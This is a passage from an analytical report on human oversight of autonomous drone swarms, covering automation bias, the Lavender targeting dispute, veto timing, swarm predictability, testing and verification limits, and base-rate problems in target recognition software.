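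Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The design would give the cadets about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who rightly kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful. That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of training, and the civilians took the test three years before the cadets. The cadets also got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians, although the statistical model adjusts for this. Neither group was exhausted, under fire or responsible for a real attack.

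*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

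Although the robot had told people that it could be wrong, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases where it disagreed in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. But they were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

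Participants could not look at the symbol again, so it was reasonable to defer to a partner that might have seen it better. The task did not resemble real targeting, but it shows how readily people follow advice they cannot check. A reviewer with a blurred picture and a few seconds is in a similar position. The cadets, who could compare the aircraft with a guide, followed wrong advice far less often. The tasks and participants differed too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that giving reviewers evidence they can examine matters at least as much as telling them to be careful.

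Wrong suggestions from software can mislead even experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. When software is usually right, people can therefore find it harder to catch its rare errors.

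People trust software more for some tasks than for others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethical decisions, nobody with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could judge morality, though they might still trust one to recognise a tank. Advice also does not always improve performance. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats, automatic cues did not help operators who were alert. With the cues, fatigue did not worsen detection, but it made operators more confident in their false alarms.

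Armies can look for automation bias in their own records. The Cipher Brief proposes treating approval rates near 100% under heavy workload as a warning, though such rates might also mean that the software is very accurate. During exercises, a commander could test this by inserting proposals known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns lists of people to attack, not drone swarms. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to examine the intelligence behind the system's choices. One source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp"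 and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. It said its procedures also require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target.

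These accounts partly concern different things, since the IDF described what its rules require and Abraham's source described what officers did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would make independent checking more important. However, Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the systems.

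The 20-second figure is therefore an allegation, not an established standard for reviewing targets. It is still useful for the staffing calculation because it shows how much the time needed for a review depends on the kind of target. A reviewer with a clear picture may be able to recognise a tank in 20 seconds, but cannot establish from intelligence records in that time that a particular man is a fighter.

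### Approval and veto

If an overloaded reviewer does nothing, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, but a drone that attacks unless vetoed will go ahead. Relying on a veto therefore lets a swarm act faster, but it puts civilians at greater risk when the reviewer is busy.

A supervisor can stop an attack only if the warning leaves enough time to judge the target. That time is the interval between the warning and the strike, minus the time it takes to notice the warning and the radio delay in both directions. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian tests in which drones had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away. At 30 metres per second, a drone covers 500 metres in about 17 seconds. If the supervisor takes five seconds to notice the warning and the link takes one second each way, ten seconds remain. A 20-second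 review would finish after the strike, and two simultaneous warnings would leave about five seconds for each.

Designers can lengthen the warning by making drones circle before attacking, but circling uses power and the drones may lose the target. The supervisor also needs current information. If position data are half a minute old, as they were for one OFFSET commander, a supervisor might try to stop a drone that has already struck.

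A veto sometimes makes more sense than approval. The Cipher Brief cites Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. If it had to wait for approval during a mass attack, more drones could get through and more people could be killed. This argument is convincing for attack drones in the air, which are military objects and will soon do harm. It does not apply to a parked truck, because waiting to identify it usually does not put anyone in comparable danger.

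### Explanations on the supervisor's screen

Explanations might help supervisors notice mistakes, but reading them takes time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this with five videos of rescue missions, each about 90 seconds long. The videos showed drones changing course because, for example, they had detected mist or a person. Some of these detections were false. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one video, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

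When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the online workers understood both events if the explanations were brief, compared with 48% if they were detailed. Because the workers were spread over five videos, the difference is only a few people.

Workload rose when more events and explanations arrived together. The median score was 66.0 or 72.5 in the videos with one event, compared with 86.0 and 84.5 in the two videos that combined a correct report with a false one. The 86.0 score came from the video with brief explanations, so the study does not show that longer explanations increase workload. The median was 74.0 in another video with two events, where both reports were correct and people had to switch less between the map and the drones' cameras.

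The false reports are more worrying for armed swarms. Five of the seven experienced participants believed a drone that mistakenly reported finding a person. More than 80% of the online workers checked the camera view, or wanted to, when one event occurred, but only about 20% reported looking at both drones' video when there were two. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. However, every video included some form of explanation, so the study could not show how people would have done without one.

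*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports more favourable results. Information about the software's reasoning helped people use its advice on managing uncrewed vehicles, but showing how confident the software was did not make them more accurate or faster, or reduce their workload. Participants had no second task to distract them, so the results might differ for a busy supervisor. Together with the swarm study, these findings suggest that a display should briefly give the reason for a proposed attack and put the relevant picture next to it, so that the supervisor does not have to search for it.

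### Judging the whole attack in advance

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that commanders do not approve each projectile. An artillery commander chooses a target, the number of shells and the time, weighs the expected harm to civilians, and gives one order. Nobody can call back a shell in flight. A commander could judge a swarm attack the same way before launch. This would save considerable labour, since one person can study an attack for an hour in the same total working time that 48 reviewers use in 75 seconds.

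The duty to verify targets in Additional Protocol I does not mention a separate approval for each munition, which supports part of this reply. The comparison with artillery works well if the commander already knows what the drones can strike. At an isolated radar station, for instance, a commander may be able to confirm that every object the software could select is military and that no civilians are nearby.

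Checking targets before an attack works less well if the drones must find their own. Unlike a commander who orders artillery fire on a chosen crossroads, one who sends a swarm to attack military trucks in a valley cannot check the targets beforehand, because nobody has found them yet.

A longer attack also gives civilians more time to enter the area. If civilian vehicles arrive at random at an average of λ per hour, the chance that at least one arrives within T hours is 1 − e^(−λT). At an average of one vehicle an hour, the chance is below 2% during a shell's one-minute flight but 63% during a swarm's hour-long search. The software might recognise the vehicle as civilian, but the commander can no longer rely on the area being empty. Limiting the search's area and duration reduces this risk, and a working radio link would let the commander stop the attack if circumstances changed.

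Sometimes operators have no link to the drones. On 6 July 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Russian operators launched about six drones that they had no way to contact towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The software on one drone chose a target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people. The deaths do not prove that the software misidentified anything, because the drone missed its target, as a shell could also have done. But the operators had to decide before launch whether the station was a military objective and how much an attack would endanger people living nearby, and they could not correct a mistaken judgement once the drones were in the air.

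Artillery crews can calculate roughly where their shells will land. To make a comparable judgement about a swarm, a commander must know where the drones might go and how they might divide the targets among themselves.

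## Can a commander predict what a swarm will do?

A commander can predict the parts of a swarm's behaviour that people have planned, such as where it launches and which area it searches. Commanders will find it harder to predict emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the drones and that nobody programmed into any one of them.

### How simple rules produce group behaviour

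In 1987, the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds animated flocks of birds by giving each bird three rules:

- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: match the average speed and direction of nearby birds.
- Cohesion: steer towards the average position of nearby birds.

No bird leads, and no rule describes the flock. Yet the birds turn together and stream around obstacles much as real starlings do.

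Suppose 20 drones follow these rules, and each responds only to drones within 50 metres. They reach a tall building, and ten pass it on each side. If the two groups emerge 45 metres apart, cohesion draws them back together. If they emerge 55 metres apart, neither group responds to the other, and they fly on as two swarms, even though no rule tells them to split. A commander would need to know the building's width, the wind and each drone's position on approach to predict the split, and might still have to simulate the flight. The split could be harmless, but it could also send ten armed drones over a village.

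Thresholds like this are common in swarm models. In the simulations in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026), drones on the same side repel each other when they are less than two units apart, attract each other between two and three units, and have no effect on each other beyond three.

Designers have the opposite problem, because they know what the group should do and must find rules that produce it. They often find these rules by trial and error, according to *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018). *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found no general method for relating individual rules to group behaviour. Some of the experts consulted or cited in the study think emergent behaviour is inherently unpredictable, while others think people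 can predict simple patterns but not the details. The flocking example fits the second view, because the 20 drones will almost certainly stay together over open ground, but it is hard to predict what they will do at the building.

Armies can make a swarm more predictable by using a central controller, but this makes the swarm somewhat less resilient. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that resilience and speed may matter most in an attack on air defences, while predictability may matter most in an attack on less protected targets.

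### Three reasons a prediction can fail

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as how well a person can say beforehand how an AI system will behave. This covers both correct behaviour and mistakes. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, found that predictability also depends on the system's surroundings and on how well people understand the system, as summarised in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021). A prediction can therefore fail because of the technical system, changes in its environment, or the user's understanding of it.

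Technical unpredictability means the system does not perform as it did before. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes in the input to modern machine-learning models may cause chaotic changes in the output. Hardware can also vary. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), Phillips, Tran and Bradley flew eight drones with identical equipment and software. In one test, radio delays varied much more for two of the drones than for the other six, and the researchers did not look into why. In a swarm, one drone's delay affects others waiting for its messages.

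Even a swarm that works perfectly can surprise its commander, because it responds to things that nobody knew about at launch. In 2016, the US military released 103 small Perdix drones from three combat aircraft. When testing began, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. More testing could not have produced these plans, because the drones chose their paths in flight. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the planners had to start thinking in terms of "a box" instead. The planners could still limit the airspace the drones flew in.

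The third problem is that the commander, who has to judge the danger to civilians before an attack, may not know what others already know about the swarm. An engineer who has watched a swarm split at wide buildings can predict that it will happen again, but a commander who has taken a short course may not be able to. Training can help, though Spazian and colleagues point out that systems become harder to understand as they and their environments become more complex.

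### Why nobody can test every case

If each of n drones can be in any of k modes, such as searching, circling or returning, the swarm has kⁿ joint states. Ten drones with ten modes each have 10¹⁰, or ten billion, joint states. Testing all of them at one per second would take about 317 years.

This figure can exaggerate the problem. If the drones are interchangeable, testers may only need to know how many are in each mode, not which ones:

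| Drones, with ten modes each | All joint states | States if only the number in each mode matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 92,378 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | About 4.3 trillion |

Many states also never occur. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) calculated that two simulated drones had about 8.8 quadrillion joint states in theory but could reach only about 160,000 of them.

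However, modes leave out most of the factors that can affect what a drone does next. These include its position, battery level, view of the ground and last message from its neighbours, and each multiplies the number of cases. Even the reduced count for 100 drones is far too many cases to cover with flight tests.

Testers also cannot show that a swarm is safe by checking each drone separately. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for software agents. In one construction, each agent is so simple that a tester can check it completely in a fixed amount of time. Yet deciding whether the group is unsafe is "PSPACE-hard", which puts it among problems that no known method can solve quickly in every case. This is a worst-case result, and many real swarms may be much easier to check.

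### What a record without failures shows

Nobody can test every case, so armies have to rely on samples. Suppose a swarm completes n independent trials without a failure. If the chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the result. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

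After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be 1%. At that rate, an army would have about ten failures in 1,000 missions. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 missions without a failure.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent trials, not the number of drones. Phillips and colleagues flew all eight drones together six times, and the drones avoided every collision, even when the researchers ordered them all to the same point. This amounts to 48 flights by individual drones, but the drones avoid collisions as a group. If each swarm flight counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 39%, using the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few trials. Six flights cannot rule out a failure rate that high, though the true rate may be much lower.

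The trials must also resemble the missions. If 290 of the 300 trials took place over desert and ten over towns, only those ten count toward the failure rate over towns, and the upper bound there is about 26%. If nobody tested the swarm under jamming, the 300 trials put no bound on how often it would fail when jammed. UNIDIR (2021) notes that autonomous systems in general may not always perform in real use as they did in testing.

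Strictly, the count also starts again whenever engineers change the software, which is a problem for software that learns during use. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports that the US Defense Science Board judged existing methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". It also notes that US rules at the time let officials waive testing requirements, though not legal review, for an urgent military need. An army at war is therefore most likely to shorten its tests when conditions differ most from those it has tested.

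### What simulation and proof can establish

Simulation allows many more trials than flying, but its results depend on how well the model matches reality. Before their outdoor flights, Phillips and colleagues ran their software in a simulator with an ideal radio network. Outdoors, each drone received on average only about 60% of the messages it should have received. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) warns that methods of coordinating drones may work in simulation but cause real vehicles to oscillate or deadlock, each waiting for another to act. Few researchers check for this. Of the 330 papers on multi-robot systems that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, only 8% included outdoor experiments, and only 1% tested more than three aircraft.

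Formal verification uses mathematics to check every state a model can reach, including states that random trials might miss. Farooq and Iqbal applied it to teams of three, five and seven simulated drones that had learned by trial and error to find three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. The drones' neural networks were too complicated to check directly, so the researchers replaced each network with a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.

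The five-drone model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. Its chance of a collision during a mission was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The researchers estimated each pair's chance of colliding and added these together. The number of pairs rises from 21 with seven drones to 45 with ten. At a collision risk of 0.03% per pair, the total for ten drones would be 1.35%, above the limit even if the real risk were lower. Checking took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. Farooq and Iqbal say that going beyond seven or eight drones would require checking them in groups and combining the results.

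Their guarantee also has gaps. The trees and networks disagree on 2.1% of actions, and a mission has 200 steps. In the worst case, the proof shows only that the networks' chance of collision is at most 420%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. The evidence that collisions are rare comes from 10,000 simulated missions with the original networks, in which the collision rate was 0.2%. The results also assume that drones start at random positions across the grid, so they do not cover drones that start close together, as they might after launch from one truck.

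*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) presents a way to check whether a group of agents, however large, could reach an unsafe state, such as two of them being in a restricted area at once. Every agent has to follow one of a fixed set of templates, so the check doesn't cover a drone that departs from them because of its software or damage.

Statistical model checking can handle larger systems, but it gives estimates instead of certainty. The software runs a formal model many times with random events and estimates how often a requirement holds. A standard formula shows that about 18,500 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the swarm has ten drones or 1,000. Each run takes longer for a larger swarm, but the increase can be manageable. Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025), in *AS2FM*,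 report that checking time for their models of robot software grew in proportion to the size of the model instead of exponentially. *The SCAN Statistical Model Checker* (2026) describes another tool, still in development, for large systems with many parts running at once.

The method is weak on rare events. The rule of three applies to simulated runs too, so showing that a failure happens less than once in a million missions would take about three million runs without a failure. The result also applies only to what was modeled, so if the model leaves out children running into the road, the result does not account for them.

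Because each method misses something, researchers combine them. *AERoS* (2023), a process for assuring emergent behaviour, recommends physical or simulated tests for problems that are hard to describe mathematically, such as the movement of a faulty wheel. It recommends formal analysis for questions about how a swarm adapts. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) compares formal models, simulations and real robots. If all three agree, the result is less likely to be wrong, though they could still leave out the same feature of a battlefield.

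### Lost messages, lost drones and enemy swarms

War is likely to change the swarm itself during the mission. An experiment by Phillips and colleagues shows how lost messages affect a swarm even without an enemy. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and sent the box to the others. If a drone found that another's box overlapped its own, it braked and hovered.

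If each message independently has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance of losing four in a row is about 2.6%, which would leave a drone without an update from a neighbour for about two seconds. The four-second forecast gives some protection against such gaps, but jamming can block every message for as long as it lasts. Adding drones also adds messages. The small computer on each drone could in theory have handled a swarm of 3,968, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to become overloaded long before that.

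To be predictable, a swarm needs a rule for what its drones do when a communication link fails. Stopping in place is a good rule for drones that can hover over a field, although it might expose them to enemy fire. An armed drone could withhold its attack, return or continue with its last instruction. A commander who knows the rule can predict what each drone will try to do if it loses its link, but not necessarily which drones will lose theirs.

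The total number of drones lost can be easier to predict than the fate of any one drone, provided the drones do not tend to fail together. Suppose each of 100 drones has an independent 20% chance of being shot down. On average 80 survive, and in more than 95% of missions the number will be between 72 and 88. If there is instead a 20% chance that one event disables the whole swarm, the average is still 80, but it is not a useful forecast because either all 100 drones keep working or none do.

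It is harder to predict what the surviving drones can do. Clark and colleagues simulated a search in which each drone covered its own sector and drones were lost at a steady rate. If the drones could not share data in flight and one was lost on the way back, its findings were lost too. Letting nearby drones share findings changed the mathematical relationship between swarm size and the area successfully searched. A commander who planned for working radios could therefore badly misjudge how many drones a search would need under jamming. According to *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of the field, it was still an open research question how many robots must keep working for a swarm to complete its mission.

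An enemy swarm adds a second set of rules. In another of Clark and colleagues' simulations, attacking drones steered around nearby defenders while the defenders flew towards the attackers' average position, so each side's path depended on how the other responded. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) notes a concern that interactions between swarms could make unpredictable events more likely and escalate a conflict.

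Even so, the average result of the simulated battle followed a fairly simple formula, which related the attackers' chance of survival to the number of drones on each side and the range and firing rate of their weapons. At sharp break points, a small change in these quantities made the difference between success and failure, and Clark and colleagues found these points hard to guess beforehand. A commander in a real battle would have to estimate the enemy's numbers and weapons, and a small error near a break point could reverse the forecast. Nobody had yet compared the simulations with real drones. The formula also doesn't predict where the surviving attackers go next, which may matter more to civilians than how many survive.

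### Does the comparison with artillery hold?

Defenders can reply that commanders rarely need to predict what each drone will do. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible, but it also observes that people can usually predict the outcome of a physical process without knowing what particular atoms will do. Similarly, armies have measured how artillery shells scatter, though nobody knows exactly where the next one will land.

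Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the aim point. If the scatter follows a circular bell curve, about 94% land within 200 metres and 99.8% within 300. A commander can then judge the danger to a school 400 metres from the aim point without predicting the path of any shell.

Swarms can be predictable in the same sense. For example, drones A and B might be sent to strike two tanks that a person has chosen, with the farther tank assigned to whichever drone is closer to it. If A is 100 metres from that tank and B is 101 metres away, A takes it. A gust that pushes A back two metres reverses the assignment. Nobody could have foreseen which drone would strike which tank, but the outcome is the same because both tanks are lawful targets and the swarm attacks both. Unpredictable coordination of this kind is no more troubling than the scatter of shells, and may be less so if the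 drones are more accurate.

A commander can also limit where the drones go. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a separate safety monitor that enforces fixed rules on the swarm's less predictable software. It calculates that the chance of a hazardous failure could be below one in ten million per flight hour if the monitor's coverage exceeded 99.91%. This result is theoretical and has not yet been tested on hardware. But the approach makes sense for enforcing boundaries, because a monitor can detect that a drone is about to leave its area without predicting its route.

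The comparison becomes much weaker when the drones choose their own targets. A monitor can check a drone's position against a map, but to enforce "attack only military objectives" it would need to recognise military objectives, the same task the swarm's software might get wrong.

The number of errors to expect from a swarm also depends on where it is used. Gunners can measure the scatter of shells on an empty range because a nearby bus doesn't affect where a shell lands, but it may change the course of a drone that selects targets. Suppose the drone's software wrongly selects one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it examines. If the swarm examines five civilian vehicles on a remote road, the expected number of wrongful selections is 0.005. If the same swarm examines 2,000 in a town, the expected number is two. The error rate itself may also be higher in the town.

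Civilian casualties from artillery also depend on who is nearby, but a commander using a swarm has to know about much more ground. In the example above, 99.8% of the shells land within a circle of about 0.28 square kilometres. A swarm searching a valley ten kilometres long and two wide could select a target anywhere in the valley, an area about 70 times as large.

The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. An explanation for each strike may not be essential, since no one can explain exactly why one artillery shell landed to the left of another. A reliable forecast of errors might be enough. Forecasting the errors of a swarm that selects its own targets would require error rates measured in places like the one where the swarm will be used, an estimate of how many civilians and civilian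 objects it will encounter there, and evidence that one drone's mistake will not spread to the rest.

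## How well can software tell military targets from civilian ones?

Target recognition software sorts what a sensor detects into categories such as "tank" or "person". Some cruise missiles have for decades compared infrared images of the ground with stored ones, according to The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, but planners loaded each missile with one target or a few alternatives before launch. Newer drone software can search for any object of a given kind, including ones that nobody knew were there. Its accuracy depends on the object and the conditions.

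### From picture to target

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record each pixel's colour and brightness. Developers train a neural network to find vehicles by giving it pictures in which people have outlined and named the vehicles, and adjusting the network until its output matches those labels. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video.

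In flight, the software processes each picture in three steps:

- Detection: it marks each area that appears to contain an object.
- Classification: it assigns the object to a category, with a confidence score that usually runs from 0 to 1.
- Decision: it keeps objects whose score reaches a set threshold and drops the rest.

Many networks do the first two steps together. If several objects remain, the drone needs a rule for choosing among them. In *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the Swedish company Scaleout describes how its software gives each object a weighted score, based on criteria that users set for the mission, and passes the highest-scoring one to the steering software. Some object will always rank highest, even if all of them have been misidentified.

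Classification errors can also affect later steps. Scaleout's software estimates the distance to an object from its apparent size and the known size of that type of target. If it mistook a six-metre van for a 12-metre missile launcher, it would place the van twice as far away as it was.

All this has to happen quickly on a small computer. Scaleout aims to process each picture within 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 60 centimetres. The company's most-used network takes up about 10.7 megabytes, according to the network's developer, Ultralytics. Small networks are faster than large ones but tend to miss more objects, especially tiny or partly hidden ones.

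Distant objects cover few pixels in a camera's image, which makes them hard to identify. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes pictures 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres, a six-metre vehicle spans about seven pixels, enough to detect it but hardly enough to identify it. At 100 metres, the vehicle spans 33 pixels, but a metre-long rifle spans only five or six, the same as a metre of rake handle. A sharper camera gives the software more detail but also more data to process, while a zoom lens enlarges the target but shows less of its surroundings.

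Taking repeated pictures of a vehicle helps software correct some mistakes but not others. At 30 pictures a second, a drone that watches a van for ten seconds takes 300 pictures. If each picture carried an independent 1% chance of the software mistaking the van for a target, the chance of at least one mistake would be 95%. Designers therefore combine the results of successive pictures, which removes errors that come and go, such as those caused by a flicker of light. But if a ladder on the roof resembles a gun barrel, it will probably do so in all 300 pictures, and combining them won't correct the error. The error rates in the rest of this section are per vehicle, after any such combining.

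### Four tasks, from finding to judging

A drone that selects lawful targets by itself has to do more than recognise shapes. It must complete four tasks, which usually become harder in this order:

- Find an object, such as a vehicle beside a road.
- Name its type, such as a tank or a lorry.
- Tell whose it is.
- Judge its legal status at that moment.

A network can identify types of object well and still fail to tell whose side they belong to or whether they are lawful targets. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so recognising a T-72 does not reveal which army it belongs to. Legal status is even harder to determine, because it can depend on facts that no camera records. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, developers typically train such software on broad categories, such as "military truck", "person" or fuel storage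 tanks. A fuel tank may supply an army or heat a hospital, so labelling the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia correctly would not have made them a lawful target.

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows that a building's military status can change. A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 168 people, Air Force Times reports. The building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it from the rest of the site sometime between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had prepared the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former military officials blamed people, not AI. Better image recognition might not have helped, because the missing fact was who now used the building. But software that compares records could have helped. The Decoder reports that an automatic check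 against services such as Google Maps could flag such discrepancies for a person to review.

The difficulty of the four tasks varies greatly between kinds of target. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Target | Finding it | Naming its type | Telling whose it is | Judging its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military radar | Easy while it transmits | Fairly easy from the signal | Hard if both sides use the model | Usually follows from its type |
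| Warship | Fairly easy on open sea | Moderate | Moderate | Usually follows from its type |
| Tank | Hard if camouflaged | Fairly easy if intact and in view | Hard if both sides use the model | Usually follows from its type |
| Truck | Easy on a road | Hard to separate army from civilian models | Hard | Depends on its use |
| Person | Hard from a distance | Easy up close, but a weapon may be hard to see | Hard | Depends on conduct and condition |

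Radars are the easiest targets to identify because civilians carry almost nothing that emits similar signals. In Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?* (2024), Kallenborn points out that a child walking down the street does not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. He thinks a weapon that relies on a camera is much more prone to error. Airports and weather services also use radars, so the software still needs a good library of signals.

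Ships can be hard for software to identify. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson says that the Pentagon adapted Maven's algorithms for use on drones and trained them on a large amount of data about Chinese vessels. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but she says automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones, partly because the software was late and difficult to fit to different aircraft. Some planners would accept weaker recognition at sea because, they argue, anything still in a war zone after commercial ships have had time to leave is essentially enemy. Civilian safety would then depend more on warning ships to leave than on the software, and a fishing crew that never heard the warning would be in danger.

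Tanks have almost no civilian use, so software that recognizes a tank has usually found a military target. Exceptions include tanks on display in town squares and tanks whose crews are surrendering. Trucks are much less distinctive. In 2007, according to Scientific American, Britain hastily redesigned its Brimstone missile for Afghanistan because of fears that it might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truckload of insurgents.

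Software can classify people correctly and still select civilians if its target category is too broad. A network whose target category is "person" would select every civilian in a market without making a technical error. To do better, it would need to recognise weapons, uniforms, wounds and gestures of surrender, and even then it might mistake an armed farmer for a fighter.

### Why an accurate detector can select mostly civilians

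Suppose a detector correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones, mistakes called false positives. The share of flagged vehicles that are actually military depends on the base rate, which is the share of military targets among everything the software examines, so it may not be the roughly 99% a commander might expect.

If a detector flags 95% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones, its reliability depends on how many of each the drones examine. On a remote road with 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles, it will flag an average of 19 military vehicles and 0.2 civilian ones, so about 99% of the flagged vehicles are military. In a town with 20 military and 1,980 civilian vehicles, the same error rates produce 19 flagged military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so just over half of the flagged vehicles are civilian.

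For a detector that flags a fraction s of military objects and a fraction f of civilian ones, at a base rate b, the formula is:

share of flagged objects that are military = s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies it to four places with 20 military vehicles each.

| Civilian vehicles examined | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
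|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 180 | 19 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 1,980 | 19 | 19.8 | 49% |
| 19,980 | 19 | 199.8 | 9% |

A detector with these error rates is 95 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one, so the ratio of military to civilian vehicles is 95 times as high among flagged vehicles as among all vehicles. In the town, the ratio is 1 to 99 among all vehicles and roughly 1 to 1 among flagged ones. For 99% of the flagged vehicles to be military, the detector would have to raise the ratio by a factor of 9,801. If it still found 95% of military vehicles, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 10,300.

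Base rates also affect what a confidence score means. Suppose developers train and test a network on pictures of equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and 90% of the vehicles that score 0.9 are military, or 9 military vehicles for every civilian one. In the town, civilian vehicles are 99 times as common as military ones, so there are 9 military vehicles with this score for every 99 civilian ones, and only about 8% are military. An operator who reads the score as a 90% chance would greatly overestimate how likely a vehicle is to be military, even though the network works just as it did in testing.

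Recognition software can still work in some settings, since the same detector performs well on the remote road. Judging whether a detector is good enough requires the base rate as well as the error rate. People could raise the base rate before the software runs, for example by sending drones only to a column that intelligence analysts have already identified as military.

### What a higher threshold costs

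The simplest way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold, so that the software flags only objects with higher scores. Raising it also makes the software miss more real targets. The number of extra misses depends on how far apart the scores for military and civilian vehicles are.

In the example below, both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the 95% and 1% rates used above. The town again has 20 military and 1,980 civilian vehicles.

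| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.8 (99%) | 99 (5%) | 17% |
| Original | 19.0 (95%) | 19.8 (1%) | 49% |
| High | 16.2 (81%) | 2.0 (0.1%) | 89% |
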